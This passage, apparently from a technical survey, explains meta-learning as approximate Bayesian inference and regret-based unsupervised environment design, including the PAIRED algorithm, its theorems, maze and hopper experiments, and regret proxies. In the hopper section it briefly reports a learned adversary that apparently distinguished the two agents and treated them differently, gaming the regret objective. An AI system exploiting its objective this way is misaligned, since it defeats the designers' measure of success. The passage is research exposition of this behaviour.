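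The mixture also has a modest worst-case guarantee. Since ξ(x) is at least P(τ)P(x | τ), the total extra loss compared with a predictor given the task is at most log(1/P(τ)). For a task with a prior probability of one in a thousand, the extra loss is at most about 10 bits, however long the sequence, but there is no such limit for a task with a prior probability of zero.

A real network matches the mixture only if it has enough capacity to represent it and training reaches the minimum. Even then, it matches the mixture only on sequences like those the training prior produces. The network also needs memory. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, proved that a model whose predictions ignore earlier observations cannot in general approach the mixture, however expressive it is. Such a model fails even when the mixture contains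 only two coins with different biases.

The memory may need to hold very little. For a coin of unknown bias, the numbers of heads and tails so far are a sufficient statistic, so the rest of the history adds nothing to the prediction. An ideal predictor moves through a grid of counts, in which heads-tails and tails-heads lead to the same point. Ortega and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 20 long short-term memory (LSTM) cells on sequences of ten flips, and a two-dimensional projection of its memory states closely resembled this grid. But the loss penalises only bad predictions, so a network can also store the order of the flips without penalty.

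Meta-training is most useful when exact inference is intractable. Snell, Bencomo and Griffiths (2023), in *A Metalearned Neural Circuit for Nonparametric Bayesian Inference*, studied a learner that sorts items into an unknown number of classes. Under their prior, the next item belongs to an existing class with probability proportional to that class's size so far, and to a new class with probability proportional to a constant. The exact posterior is intractable, but examples are easy to generate from the prior. A recurrent network trained on such examples ran faster than particle filters, a standard approximation that tracks many weighted guesses at once, and predicted as well or better.

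### From predictions to actions

For an agent, the tasks are levels and the return replaces the log loss. Training then maximises

$$\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,U_\theta(\pi)$$

so its optimum is by definition the Bayes-optimal policy for that prior.

Such a policy explores without any separate incentive to do so. Suppose an agent has two pulls and two levers. One lever pays 1 with probability 0.52. The other pays 1 with an unknown probability, with all values equally likely. Pulling the familiar lever twice is worth 1.04. Pulling the unknown lever first is worth only 0.5 on that pull, but if it pays, the estimate of its probability rises to 2/3 and the agent can pull it again. If it doesn't pay, the agent can go back to the familiar lever:

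$$0.5 + \tfrac12\times\tfrac23 + \tfrac12\times 0.52 \approx 1.09$$

Finding this policy is harder than learning to predict, because the next observation supplies the correct answer for a prediction but not for an action. Ortega and colleagues give two training methods. One assumes that an expert who knows the level can supply the right action at every training step, and trains the network to predict that action from the agent's own history. By the log-loss argument, the network ends up choosing each action with the posterior probability that it is the expert's choice, which is Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. In the example, the expert would choose the unknown lever whenever its probability exceeded 0.52, so the network chooses it 48% of the time on the first pull. If the network pulls the familiar lever first, it learns nothing and again chooses the unknown lever 48% of the time on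 the last pull, when exploring has no benefit.

The other recipe needs only rewards. The network learns to estimate the total future reward of each action given the history, while its choices shift gradually from random to the action with the highest estimate. The optimum accounts for the remaining steps. In both recipes, the agent must choose its own actions during training, because an expert's actions would reveal which level the agent is in.

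The log(1/P(τ)) bound on extra loss does not apply to actions. An agent learns only from what it tries, and a single action can be ruinous, whereas a predictor receives evidence whatever it predicts. Meta-training on a mistaken prior would not protect the Bayesian agent that failed in Aryal and colleagues' trap bandit.

### Testing trained networks against exact solutions

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using 14 tasks with known optimal solutions, each lasting 20 steps. In ten tasks, the network predicted coin flips, draws from three categories, or numbers from exponential or Gaussian distributions, under various priors. The other four were two-armed bandits with either coin-flip or Gaussian rewards. All the networks were LSTMs, with a memory of 64 numbers for prediction and 512 for bandits, although an optimal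 coin predictor needs to store only two numbers.

Mikulik and colleagues compared behaviour in the prediction tasks by giving the network and the exact Bayesian predictor the same observations and summing the KL divergence between their predictions. In the bandit tasks, they compared rewards because several policies can be equally good. Across 500 episodes and ten training runs per task, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimal agents. The match largely persisted in 30-step episodes, although the networks had trained only on 20-step ones.

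They also made these comparisons at intervals during training. Runs with different initial weights varied at first, then approached the Bayes-optimal policy along similar paths. The networks mastered some steps within an episode earlier than others. The theory predicts only where training should end, so these runs are good evidence that ordinary gradient descent can get there, at least on small tasks.

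Mikulik and colleagues then asked whether the network and the Bayesian agent perform the same computation internally. They borrowed the idea of simulation from computer science. One machine simulates another if a fixed map translates every state of the second machine into a state of the first so that

- the two states still correspond after both machines receive the same input, and
- both machines give the same output from corresponding states.

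For a coin predictor, the map might translate each memory state of the network into a pair of counts, one for heads and one for tails. If the next flip is heads, the new memory state must translate into the same pair with the heads count increased by one. Two machines that simulate each other are computationally equivalent.

Because the network's states are continuous, Mikulik and colleagues tested for approximate simulation. They reduced the network's memory to its main directions of variation, then trained a second, small network to translate states from one machine to the other. State dissimilarity measures how far the translated states are from the actual ones. Output dissimilarity measures how much the output changes if the other machine continues from the translated state.

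Translating the network's states into Bayesian ones produced only small differences in both states and outputs. In the opposite direction, the state differences were mostly small, but the outputs differed noticeably in some tasks. This is probably because the networks store more information than they need. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave the network in two different states, and a map from counts to network states can assign only one state to each pair of counts.

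Untrained networks often had state dissimilarity no worse than that of trained networks, particularly in the bandits, which weakens part of this result. Mikulik and colleagues suspect a reservoir effect. A large recurrent network with random weights sends almost every history to a different memory state, so its memory holds a complete but scrambled record of the inputs. A flexible map can learn to compute the number of heads from this record even if the network has not computed it. The simplicity of the memory is no better as evidence, since the main directions explained 93–98% of the variation before training and 88–97% after it.

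The reservoir effect also makes the low output dissimilarity from network to Bayesian agent less informative. If a map can recover the counts from almost any memory, the Bayesian agent will predict correctly from them, and its predictions will match those of any network that already behaves optimally. The reverse direction is a stricter test because the network has to continue from a state that the researchers implant, but the results were mixed. They are also hard to interpret because the procedure set the rest of the network's memory to average values, which may have disrupted the network. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence of Bayes-optimal behaviour than of a shared internal computation.

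### Sources that change without warning

In a stationary coin task, a predictor only needs to count heads and tails. Genewein and colleagues (2023) made the problem harder by changing the coin's bias at unannounced points in a sequence of 256 flips. An exact Bayesian predictor then has to average over all the ways the sequence might divide into segments, and the number of ways grows exponentially with the sequence's length. Efficient exact algorithms exist only for certain priors over the switching points. One of them, Partition Tree Weighting, assumes a switch at the midpoint with probability one half, then applies the same rule recursively within each half.

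Genewein and colleagues trained recurrent networks, LSTMs, versions of both with an added stack memory, and transformers. On 10,000 new sequences, they compared each network with the exact algorithm for its training prior. The best training run of every architecture was close to optimal, except that the plain recurrent network did slightly worse on data from the Partition Tree Weighting prior. On data from a second prior, which allows every possible division into segments, every run of every architecture matched the exact algorithm almost perfectly. When all segments had the same length, the networks learned to anticipate the switches.

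So a network can approximate a fairly elaborate inference algorithm that nobody programmed into it. But it learns to account for change only if its training data contain change. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on 64-symbol sequences in which each symbol stands for a pair of letters, and each letter follows its own fixed transition probabilities. They then tested sequences in which both sets of probabilities changed after 256 symbols. The Bayesian predictor for the training prior treats all symbols as evidence about a single unchanging source, so the old evidence keeps distorting its predictions. In theory, the extra loss from the change should still be 0.345 bits per symbol at symbol 1,024, twice the extra loss from changing one set. The transformer's extra loss was 0.350 bits.

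### Belief states inside transformers

Recent work on transformers has looked for the posterior itself. It often uses a hidden Markov process, in which an unobserved state changes at random and influences each visible symbol. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as a summary of the history that is as good as the full history for predicting the entire future. For a hidden Markov process, the posterior over the current hidden state is such a summary. Each new symbol changes it as follows:

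$$b'(j) = \frac{e(j)\sum_i b(i)\,m(i,j)}{\sum_k e(k)\sum_i b(i)\,m(i,k)}$$

Here b and b′ are the posteriors before and after the symbol, m(i, j) is the probability of moving from hidden state i to hidden state j, and e(j) is the probability that state j produces the symbol. With three hidden states, every posterior is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. For some processes, the points that can occur form a fractal.

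*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) looks for this geometry in transformers trained only to predict the next symbol. A linear map from the residual stream, the activations that a transformer passes from layer to layer, recovered the belief states, including the fractal. For some processes the information was spread over several layers. The activations also carried information about the whole future, beyond what the next prediction requires.

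This answers some of the doubts about the simulation test. A linear map can compute far less than the multi-layer map that Mikulik and colleagues used. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026), which extends the experiment to a range of model sizes, also reports that the encoding was weaker at some checkpoints midway through training, so the transformers did not simply have it from the start. The activations may still contain a belief state that the network doesn't use in that form. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) concerns a different ability. Each sequence begins with the transition and symbol probabilities of a new process, and training directly targets the posterior over hidden states. Such an experiment can show that a transformer can perform the update, but not that learning to predict symbols leads it to do so.

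Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, describe a method that needs no access to activations. They let a trained transformer continue a sequence of coin flips with its own predictions for many steps, record the frequency of heads in the completed sequence, and repeat. The spread of these frequencies measures the transformer's uncertainty about the coin's bias. Starting from an empty sequence gives its prior, and starting from observed flips gives its posterior. For a transformer trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases, both were close to the exact distributions. This method reveals more than a single prediction does, because different posteriors with the same mean give the same prediction for the next flip.

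### Steering a Bayesian predictor with a prompt

If a trained network is a Bayesian predictor, a prompt is evidence, and Bayes' rule limits what it can do. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* by training LSTMs and transformers on coins with uniformly distributed biases, then searching for six-input prompts that would adapt the networks to a new target.

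When the target was a single coin with bias 0.2, no sequence of six real flips was enough to make the networks predict optimally. This is because even an exact Bayesian predictor gives heads a probability of 0.25 after one head in six flips, and 0.125 after none. A long enough prompt with 20% heads would work. A soft prompt of six numerical vectors, which need not correspond to any real symbol, made both networks predict optimally.

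When the target was an equal mixture of coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, no prompt reached the optimum, even though training had covered both biases. Starting from a uniform prior, any sequence of flips produces a posterior with a single peak, but the mixture needs two. Soft prompts improved the predictions but fell short even with 25 vectors, whereas adjusting the networks' weights solved the problem. A prompt can thus pick out one task from the training prior, but it may be unable to restrict the predictor to a mixture of two particular tasks.

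The theory covers only prompts made of real symbols, which excludes soft prompts. In another experiment in the same study, a soft prompt made a transformer with random weights predict nearly optimally, both for the two-coin mixture and for coins of any bias. The transformer's performance collapsed soon after 50 flips, the length used for tuning. Near-Bayesian predictions on short sequences are therefore weak evidence that training has built a general inference procedure into the weights.

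### When the conditions do not hold

Meta-trained networks with too little capacity can fall short of Bayes-optimal behaviour. When Mikulik and colleagues replaced the LSTM with networks that could see only the last few steps, performance fell sharply. In some tasks a window as long as the episode almost restored it, while in others performance levelled off below that of the LSTM. Feder and Urbanke found the same pattern when they hid which symbols stood for which pairs of letters and changed the code with every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, transformers with two layers were slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pair structure. Transformers with eight layers and more training nearly matched a Bayesian predictor that uses the pair structure.

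| Predictor, after 1,024 symbols | Extra loss in bits per symbol, compared with knowing the source |
|---|---|
| Bayesian, uses the hidden pair structure | 0.038 |
| Transformer, eight layers, more training | 0.040 |
| Bayesian, ignores the pair structure | 0.124 |
| Transformer, two layers | 0.134–0.143 |

When a network has limited capacity, the choice of loss determines what kind of error remains. In *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*, Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025) trained networks to output a posterior over a model's parameters. They compared the two directions of the KL divergence, which have the same minimum if the network can represent the true posterior exactly. On a one-dimensional nonlinear regression problem, the forward direction, which penalises missing plausible parameters, gave a prediction error of 16.11. The reverse direction, which penalises including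 implausible ones, gave an error of 0.39, almost as good as the 0.37 of a sampling method that has to start again for each dataset.

Departures from the training prior can also be useful. When training uses a fixed list of tasks drawn from a much broader distribution, the Bayes-optimal predictor for the training data considers only the listed tasks. But if the list is long enough, transformers behave as if their prior were the broader distribution, which helps them with new tasks. With lists of intermediate length, they first generalise in this way and later specialise in the listed tasks. Previous studies had observed both effects in predictions, and Aswadi and colleagues found them in the recovered posteriors too. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) models such a transformer as a weighted blend of a memorising and a generalising predictor, with weights that depend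 on the amount of training and the number of tasks. With three fitted parameters, the model predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly, including in settings not used for the fit. In environment design, therefore, the list of training levels does not fully determine the prior on which a network acts.

The strongest evidence against a Bayesian account comes from language models. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a property that Bayesian predictions must have when the order of the data carries no information. On average, the predictor's own expected future observations should not change its prediction. After three heads in four flips, for example, the prediction is 2/3. It will rise to 5/7 if the next flip is heads and fall to 4/7 if it is tails, and the average is

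$$\tfrac23\times\tfrac57+\tfrac13\times\tfrac47=\tfrac23$$

Falck and colleagues found violations of this property in language models. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. They concluded that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, is not Bayesian.

That conclusion holds for the claim that these models treat a list of examples as an ideal statistician would. It is less decisive against the meta-learning theory, which predicts only that a model approaches the Bayesian mixture for its own training data. Order matters a great deal in ordinary text, so even a perfect predictor of text could fail the test. Nobody can compute the exact mixture for internet text, so this version of the theory is hard to confirm or refute. Genewein and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that limited data, capacity and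 optimisation may keep large models from reaching the Bayesian optimum, but they expect the models to come closer as they improve.

The most serious failure for robustness occurs when the true environment is outside the training prior, because a network that has learned the prior well also learns its mistakes. Feder and Urbanke shuffled the symbols in their pair sequences so that the letters no longer followed independent rules. A Bayesian predictor that assumes independence cannot recover, however much data it sees. In one version of the test, its theoretical lasting extra loss was 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, the exact Bayesian predictor was losing 2.299 bits and the transformer 2.309.

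A network that approximates the Bayesian predictor less closely can be more robust. In 2023, Genewein and colleagues tested their coin predictors on segment lengths drawn from a different distribution than in training. Networks trained on the Partition Tree Weighting prior did slightly better than the exact algorithm, but those that matched the algorithm most closely lost most of this advantage. All the networks predicted less well on sequences much longer than those in training.

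Better training on a fixed prior therefore cannot by itself produce a policy that copes with errors in that prior. Ortega and colleagues suggested changing the prior during training in response to the network's performance, which is what an adversary does when it chooses levels by regret.

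## How does an adversary generate training environments from regret?

In unsupervised environment design (UED), the training levels change in response to the policy. The policy is called the student, and the process that chooses its levels is called the adversary. The student starts out random and trains on the adversary's levels. The adversary then chooses new levels based on the student's new behaviour, and the cycle repeats until the policy stops changing or the computing budget runs out. The developer has to specify which levels are possible, but not how likely each one is.

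### From decision rules to training schemes

Dennis and colleagues, who introduced UED, call the developer's unfinished environment an underspecified partially observable Markov decision process. Like the standard kind, it has a set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations, along with a discount factor and rules for how states change, what the agent observes and what reward it gets. The addition is a set of possible settings for the free parameters, which now affect how states change. The parameters can change from step to step, in which case a level is a sequence of settings. For example, a robot simulator might apply a different outside force to the robot at every step. *COvolve* (2026) uses the same formalism for environments that language models generate.

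An environment policy Λ assigns to every student policy π a distribution over levels. The three training schemes from the first section differ only in this assignment:

| Training scheme | Levels assigned to policy π | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | A fixed distribution, here uniform, whatever π is | Uniform averaging |
| Return-minimising adversary | The level where π has its lowest return | Maximin |
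| Regret-maximising adversary | The level where π has its highest regret | Minimax regret |

We can connect these level assignments to the decision rules by scoring each policy by its average return on the levels assigned to it. Under domain randomization, the policy with the best score is the one that uniform averaging picks, and with a return-minimising adversary, it is the maximin choice. For regret, a low return on the highest-regret level is hard to interpret without knowing what return was achievable there. Dennis and colleagues therefore mix that level with a baseline distribution, in proportions that make the score fall as the policy's largest regret rises.

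The three policies from the first section show that such an assignment is possible. A returns 0.4 in both levels, so it scores 0.4 whatever levels it gets. If B gets each level half the time, it scores 0.5. If C gets level 1 six times in seven, it scores 0.6. These scores rank C above B and B above A, as minimax regret does. Dennis and colleagues prove that, with finitely many deterministic policies, some environment policy reproduces any ranking that meets two weak conditions. If one policy's worst return is higher than another's best, it must not rank lower, and policies with the same constant return must rank equally. So almost any decision rule corresponds to some way of choosing levels, though the proof doesn't give a practical way to find those levels.

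Under maximin and minimax regret, the levels depend on the policy, unlike levels drawn from an ordinary prior. Dennis (2023), in *On Problem Specification and Self-Referential Claims*, interprets maximin as the claim that "the world is one of the worst for your policy", which he argues can be much easier to write down than a good prior. A chess programmer specifying a distribution over opponents would probably choose something simple, and since no simple model plays perfect chess, the agent would not need to play perfectly either. Asking for the best result against the worst-case opponent is shorter to specify, and a policy that achieves it will do well against any opponent. Dennis concludes that a Bayesian designer may do best to build a non-Bayesian agent.

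### Why regret excludes unsolvable levels

An adversary that minimises the student's return is rewarded for building unsolvable mazes. Once it has walled off the goal, every sequence of actions earns 0, so the student cannot learn which actions are better. Changing the level would not lower the return any further, so training stops making progress.

Domain randomization has a different weakness in that its levels rarely have any structure. There are more than 10^43 ways to place 50 walls on the 169 free tiles of Dennis and colleagues' mazes, and very few look like corridors or rooms. In *PAIRED*, Jaques and Dennis (2021) show that an agent trained on random obstacles failed to find the goal in a simple grid of four rooms. Random training could have produced this layout, but it was so unlikely that the agent had never learned to walk around walls.

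Every policy has zero regret on an unsolvable maze, so an adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by generating one. Regret is positive on any maze that the student fails but another policy could solve. Exact regret is hard to compute because it requires the best possible return on each maze, and finding that return means solving the maze.

### The PAIRED algorithm

Dennis and colleagues estimate the best return with a second agent. Their algorithm, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), trains three networks together. The protagonist is the student. The antagonist is a second agent that plays the same levels, and the adversary builds them. Each round has four steps:

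1. The adversary generates a level θ.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes in it, separately.
3. The algorithm estimates the regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates all three networks. The adversary and the antagonist receive the estimated regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

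With M episodes per agent, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Regret}}(\theta) = \max_{i} U_\theta(\tau^A_i) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} U_\theta(\tau^P_i)$$

where τ is one episode and the letters A and P stand for antagonist and protagonist. If the antagonist's best return is 0.9 and the protagonist averages 0.2, the adversary earns 0.7. If the goal is out of reach, both agents get 0 and so does the adversary. Dennis and colleagues found that taking the antagonist's best episode made the adversary's reward less noisy.

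The adversary and the antagonist are allies, since both gain when the antagonist does well and the protagonist does badly. But within a given level, the protagonist and antagonist can't affect each other's returns, so each can only raise its own. Dennis and colleagues therefore also tried giving these two agents the environment's ordinary reward and using regret only for the adversary. The agents learned to solve longer mazes this way, probably because regret makes each agent's reward vary with the other's luck. Even so, the settings Dennis and colleagues chose for the tests on new mazes used regret for all three networks.

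### Why the levels start easy

The maze reward depends on speed. An agent that reaches the goal at step M of an episode that can last at most T steps receives

$$R = 1 - 0.9\,\frac{M}{T}$$

and an agent that never reaches it receives 0. Suppose that T is 250, the antagonist always takes the shortest route, and the protagonist fails everywhere. A maze with a 10-step solution then has a regret of 0.964, while one with a 100-step solution has a regret of 0.64. The adversary earns most by building the 10-step maze. Once the protagonist can solve it quickly, its regret falls towards 0, and the adversary has to build something harder to earn a reward. The result is a curriculum, in which the levels become harder as the protagonist improves, although nobody has specified a measure of difficulty.

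This argument depends on the bonus for speed. If every success earned a reward of 1, the two mazes would have the same regret and the adversary would not favor starting with the easier one. In practice, some ordering may still emerge, because the antagonist will usually learn to solve short mazes first and the regret estimate is positive only on mazes it solves. The curriculum can also stall if the highest regret is on levels where no policy could reduce it, a problem that *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) addresses.

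### When minimax regret guarantees success

Dennis and colleagues prove that minimax regret finds a successful policy if success is clearly separate from failure. The theorem assumes that every return is either a success, between S_min and S_max, or a failure, between F_min and F_max, and that the gap between the two ranges, S_min − F_max, is wider than either range. It also assumes that some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible. Any minimax-regret policy then also succeeds on all those levels.

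The proof bounds the regret of π*. On a solvable level, both π* and the best policy succeed, so their returns differ by at most S_max − S_min. On an unsolvable level, both fail, so their returns differ by at most F_max − F_min. Both differences are smaller than g, so the largest regret of π* is below g. A policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least g there. This exceeds the largest regret of π*, so that policy cannot be the minimax-regret choice.

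Neither maximin nor averaging over a prior has this property. Suppose returns from 75 to 100 count as success and returns from −1 to 0 count as failure. If one policy returns 0 in both of two levels and another returns 100 in one and −1 in the other, maximin picks the first, which never succeeds, because its worst return is 0 rather than −1. Averaging fails in an example with five levels and six policies. A steady policy returns 75 in every level, while five risky policies each return 100 in four levels and 0 in the remaining one, which is different for each policy. The steady policy always succeeds, but under a uniform prior it averages 75 and each risky policy averages 80. Changing the prior does not help, because under every prior at least one risky policy averages 80 or more.

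The same example shows a limit of the theorem, whose proof treats a policy as either succeeding or failing on a level. A policy that acts at random can do both. An agent that picks one of the five risky policies at random has an expected return of 80 in every level. Its regret is 20, compared with 25 for the steady policy, so minimax regret over randomised policies ranks it higher even though it fails one time in five. A weaker guarantee still holds if outcomes within a level depend only on the agent's actions. Each failure on a solvable level adds at least g to the regret, so the probability of failing there is at most the larger of the two spreads divided by g, which is one third in this example.

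The maze reward does not meet the theorem's conditions either. The reward is between 0.1 and 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the spread among successes is 0.9, while the gap between failure and the slowest success is 0.1. A slow success can therefore have higher regret than a failure. A policy that takes 240 steps to solve a 10-step maze has a regret of 0.83, while one that fails a maze with a 70-step solution has a regret of 0.75. Reducing the factor 0.9 in the reward to 0.4 would satisfy the condition on the spreads, since the reward for success would then be at least 0.6, and the reward would still favour short mazes.

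### What an equilibrium of PAIRED guarantees

A second theorem from Dennis and colleagues applies if PAIRED's training ends in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing its strategy alone. It also assumes that the adversary and the antagonist are a joint best response to the protagonist, meaning that they could not raise the regret even by changing both strategies at once. Under these assumptions, the protagonist's policy is a minimax-regret policy.

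To prove this, we can treat the adversary and the antagonist as one player that chooses both a level and a policy for it. The game now has two players, and one gains exactly what the other loses. By the minimax theorem for such games, the protagonist's equilibrium strategy minimises the most that its opponent can gain:

$$\pi^P \in \arg\min_{\pi}\; \max_{\theta,\,\pi^A}\; \big[\,U_\theta(\pi^A) - U_\theta(\pi)\,\big]$$

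For any given level, the maximum over antagonist policies is the best achievable return, so the expression in brackets becomes the true regret.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) combines the two theorems to guarantee that, under the reward conditions, a student at equilibrium can solve every solvable level. Equilibria in such games often require randomising, so it is safer to conclude that the probability of failure is bounded than that success is certain.

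Without the joint response, a Nash equilibrium guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The measured regret at equilibrium cannot be positive, because the protagonist could then do better by copying the antagonist. It cannot be positive on any other level either, because the adversary would then switch to that level.

How useful this is depends on the antagonist. Suppose there are two solvable levels, both agents can solve only level 1, and the adversary always chooses level 1. If the adversary alone switches to level 2, both agents fail and the adversary still earns 0. If the antagonist alone learns to solve level 2, it gains no reward because the adversary never chooses that level. No player gains by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though the protagonist's true regret on level 2 is large. The adversary and the antagonist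 would have to change together to expose the protagonist's weakness.

*Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (Gur, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) points out that gradient-based training of several agents is not guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium, and that if the antagonist stops improving, the protagonist can learn nothing more from the adversary. One remedy is to drop the fixed roles and measure regret against whichever agent did better in the current level. Dennis and colleagues tested this with two agents and with a larger population. Both versions beat domain randomization and the return-minimising adversary on difficult mazes, but neither did as well as the original PAIRED.

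Dennis and colleagues suggest that performance fell because an adversary cannot coordinate with an antagonist whose identity keeps changing. Web experiments by Gur and colleagues make this explanation less certain. They trained agents to fill in forms and book flights on generated websites, and their version with interchangeable roles did much better than the original. But that version also rewarded the adversary for complexity only when the agents could cope with it, so the two results are not directly comparable.

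### The maze experiments

Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED in 2020 on mazes in a 15 × 15 grid with a wall around the edge. The adversary saw the whole grid. It placed the agent, then the goal, and then up to 50 walls, one at a time. The protagonist and the antagonist saw only a 5 × 5 area and the direction they were facing, so they had to explore. Both had a memory of 256 LSTM cells.

The agent's memory matters because the guarantee of success requires a single policy that can solve every solvable level. An agent with a small field of view and no memory can't tell a corridor it has already searched from a new one that looks the same. With memory, the same weights can in principle search any maze. The maze experiments were therefore also memory-based meta-learning, in which the adversary kept changing the distribution of tasks. Dennis and colleagues measured whether the agents reached the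 goal but did not examine what their memories contained.

During training, PAIRED's mazes began with few walls and short routes and gradually became more complex. The protagonist learned to solve mazes with a shortest path of about 15 steps. Domain randomization's mazes did not become harder. Students trained with a return-minimising adversary could solve only mazes with shortest paths about as long as those solved by students trained with domain randomization. Training a population of return-minimising adversaries and students did not help.

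The way the adversary built its levels also had a large effect. When it instead went through the grid tile by tile, choosing what to put on each one, the protagonist learned to solve paths of only about 2 steps. Dennis and colleagues suspect that this adversary, before training, produced mostly impossible mazes. Regret is 0 on every impossible maze, so it gives the adversary no information about how to make one solvable. Regret can therefore steer the adversary away from unsolvable levels only if the adversary sometimes produces a solvable one by chance.

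Dennis and colleagues then tested the trained agents on hand-designed mazes, without further training. They trained each method with five random seeds and gave each agent ten trials per maze. All methods did well on simple layouts with an unfamiliar number of walls, although the return-minimising adversary's agents did noticeably worse with 50 walls. The methods differed more on harder layouts. On Labyrinth, PAIRED's agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for the return-minimising adversary and 0% for domain randomization. On Maze, which is harder, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the return-minimising adversary's in none.

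These figures correspond to 20 and 9 successes in 50 trials, from only five trained agents, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The test mazes were new to the agents, but Dennis and colleagues had chosen the training settings by testing on a different labyrinth and a different maze. They tuned the return-minimising adversary the same way, so the tuning does not explain PAIRED's lead over it. The results are good evidence that regret produced more useful levels than the alternatives of the time, but much weaker evidence that the agents learned a minimax-regret policy, because an agent that fails a solvable maze in most trials still has high regret there.

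PAIRED scored lower in a later test. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained it with at most 25 walls per maze and ran 100 episodes for each of five seeds. It solved Labyrinth in 27% of episodes and Maze in none. They raised these rates to 77% and 26% by rewarding all three networks for varied behaviour and training the protagonist to imitate the antagonist. Other methods have since worked without a learned adversary.

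### The hopper experiment

Dennis and colleagues also trained a simulated one-legged robot, the MuJoCo hopper, with each level defined as a sequence of extra torques on the robot's joints. The agents first trained for 100 iterations without an adversary. Over the next 300, the experimenters raised the adversary's maximum strength from a tenth of the robot's own to equal to it, and held it there. The return-minimising adversary used its full strength to make the task impossible, and the student's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible without any such limit. When Dennis and colleagues later changed the robot's mass and the friction, PAIRED's agents performed better. These agents had no memory, so any robustness they had could not have come from adapting to a level during an episode.

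The adversary in this experiment saw only the number of the current time step, and both agents received the same torques. Without these limits, an adversary may treat the agents differently. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dennis and colleagues also tried PAIRED on a robot with an adversary that could change a joint's resistance during the episode. The adversary appeared to tell the two agents apart, making the task easier for the antagonist and applying much stronger forces to the protagonist. The researchers never established how, but the agents may have moved differently enough for the adversary to identify them from the robot's state. When the adversary treats the agents differently, the antagonist's success no longer shows that the protagonist's task was possible, so PAIRED loses its protection against unsolvable levels.

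## How close do working methods come to a minimax-regret policy?

The theorems about PAIRED assume that training reaches an equilibrium and that the adversary maximises true regret. Neither assumption is safe in practice. Measuring true regret requires computing an optimal policy for every level the adversary considers. A shortest-path search can do this in small mazes, but in most other environments a method has to use a substitute for true regret.

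### Substitutes for regret

PAIRED uses the antagonist gap, a second agent's return minus the student's. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) defines the two most common alternatives, which use the student's value function V instead of a second agent. V is a learned estimate of the return still to come, given what the student has observed.

Positive value loss (PVL) compares this estimate with what actually happens:

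$$\mathrm{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k,\; 0\Big), \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t)$$

Here δ is the error in the estimate over one step, o is an observation, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later errors. The inner sum is positive if the rest of the episode goes better than V predicted. PVL replaces negative sums with zero and averages the results.

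Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) compares V with the highest return that the student has ever obtained on the level:

$$\mathrm{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max} - V(o_t)\big)$$

Suppose a student has played three mazes many times. It has never solved maze A, where the best possible return is 0.9. It solves maze B half the time and maze C every time, and each success earns 0.8, the best possible return in both. For simplicity, let γ and λ be 1 and let V stay constant during an episode. If V is accurate, it is 0 in A, 0.4 in B and 0.8 in C. But a student that sees only a small area may be unable to tell the mazes apart, and V might then be 0.4 in all three.

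| Maze | True regret | MaxMC, accurate V | PVL, accurate V | MaxMC, V always 0.4 | PVL, V always 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, never solved | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| B, solved half the time | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C, always solved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Even with a perfect V, both substitutes miss the regret in maze A because the student has never obtained a return of 0.9. Both give maze A the same score as a maze with no path to the goal. The antagonist gap also misses the regret unless the antagonist finds the goal. With the cruder V, PVL ranks the three mazes in the reverse order of their true regret.

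*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* similarly criticizes PVL, because PVL is high when the student does better than expected, but on difficult levels the student usually does worse than expected. The paper also notes that MaxMC is suitable only if the reward comes at the end of the episode.

### Replaying and editing levels

Prioritized level replay (PLR), which Minqi Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces the learned adversary with a buffer of high-scoring levels. In its robust version, each iteration does one of two things, often with equal probability:

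- It generates random levels, lets the student play them without changing its weights, and scores them with PVL or MaxMC. High-scoring levels enter the buffer and push out low-scoring ones.
- It draws levels from the buffer, trains the student on them and updates their scores.

The probability of drawing level i depends on its rank by score and on how long ago it last came up:

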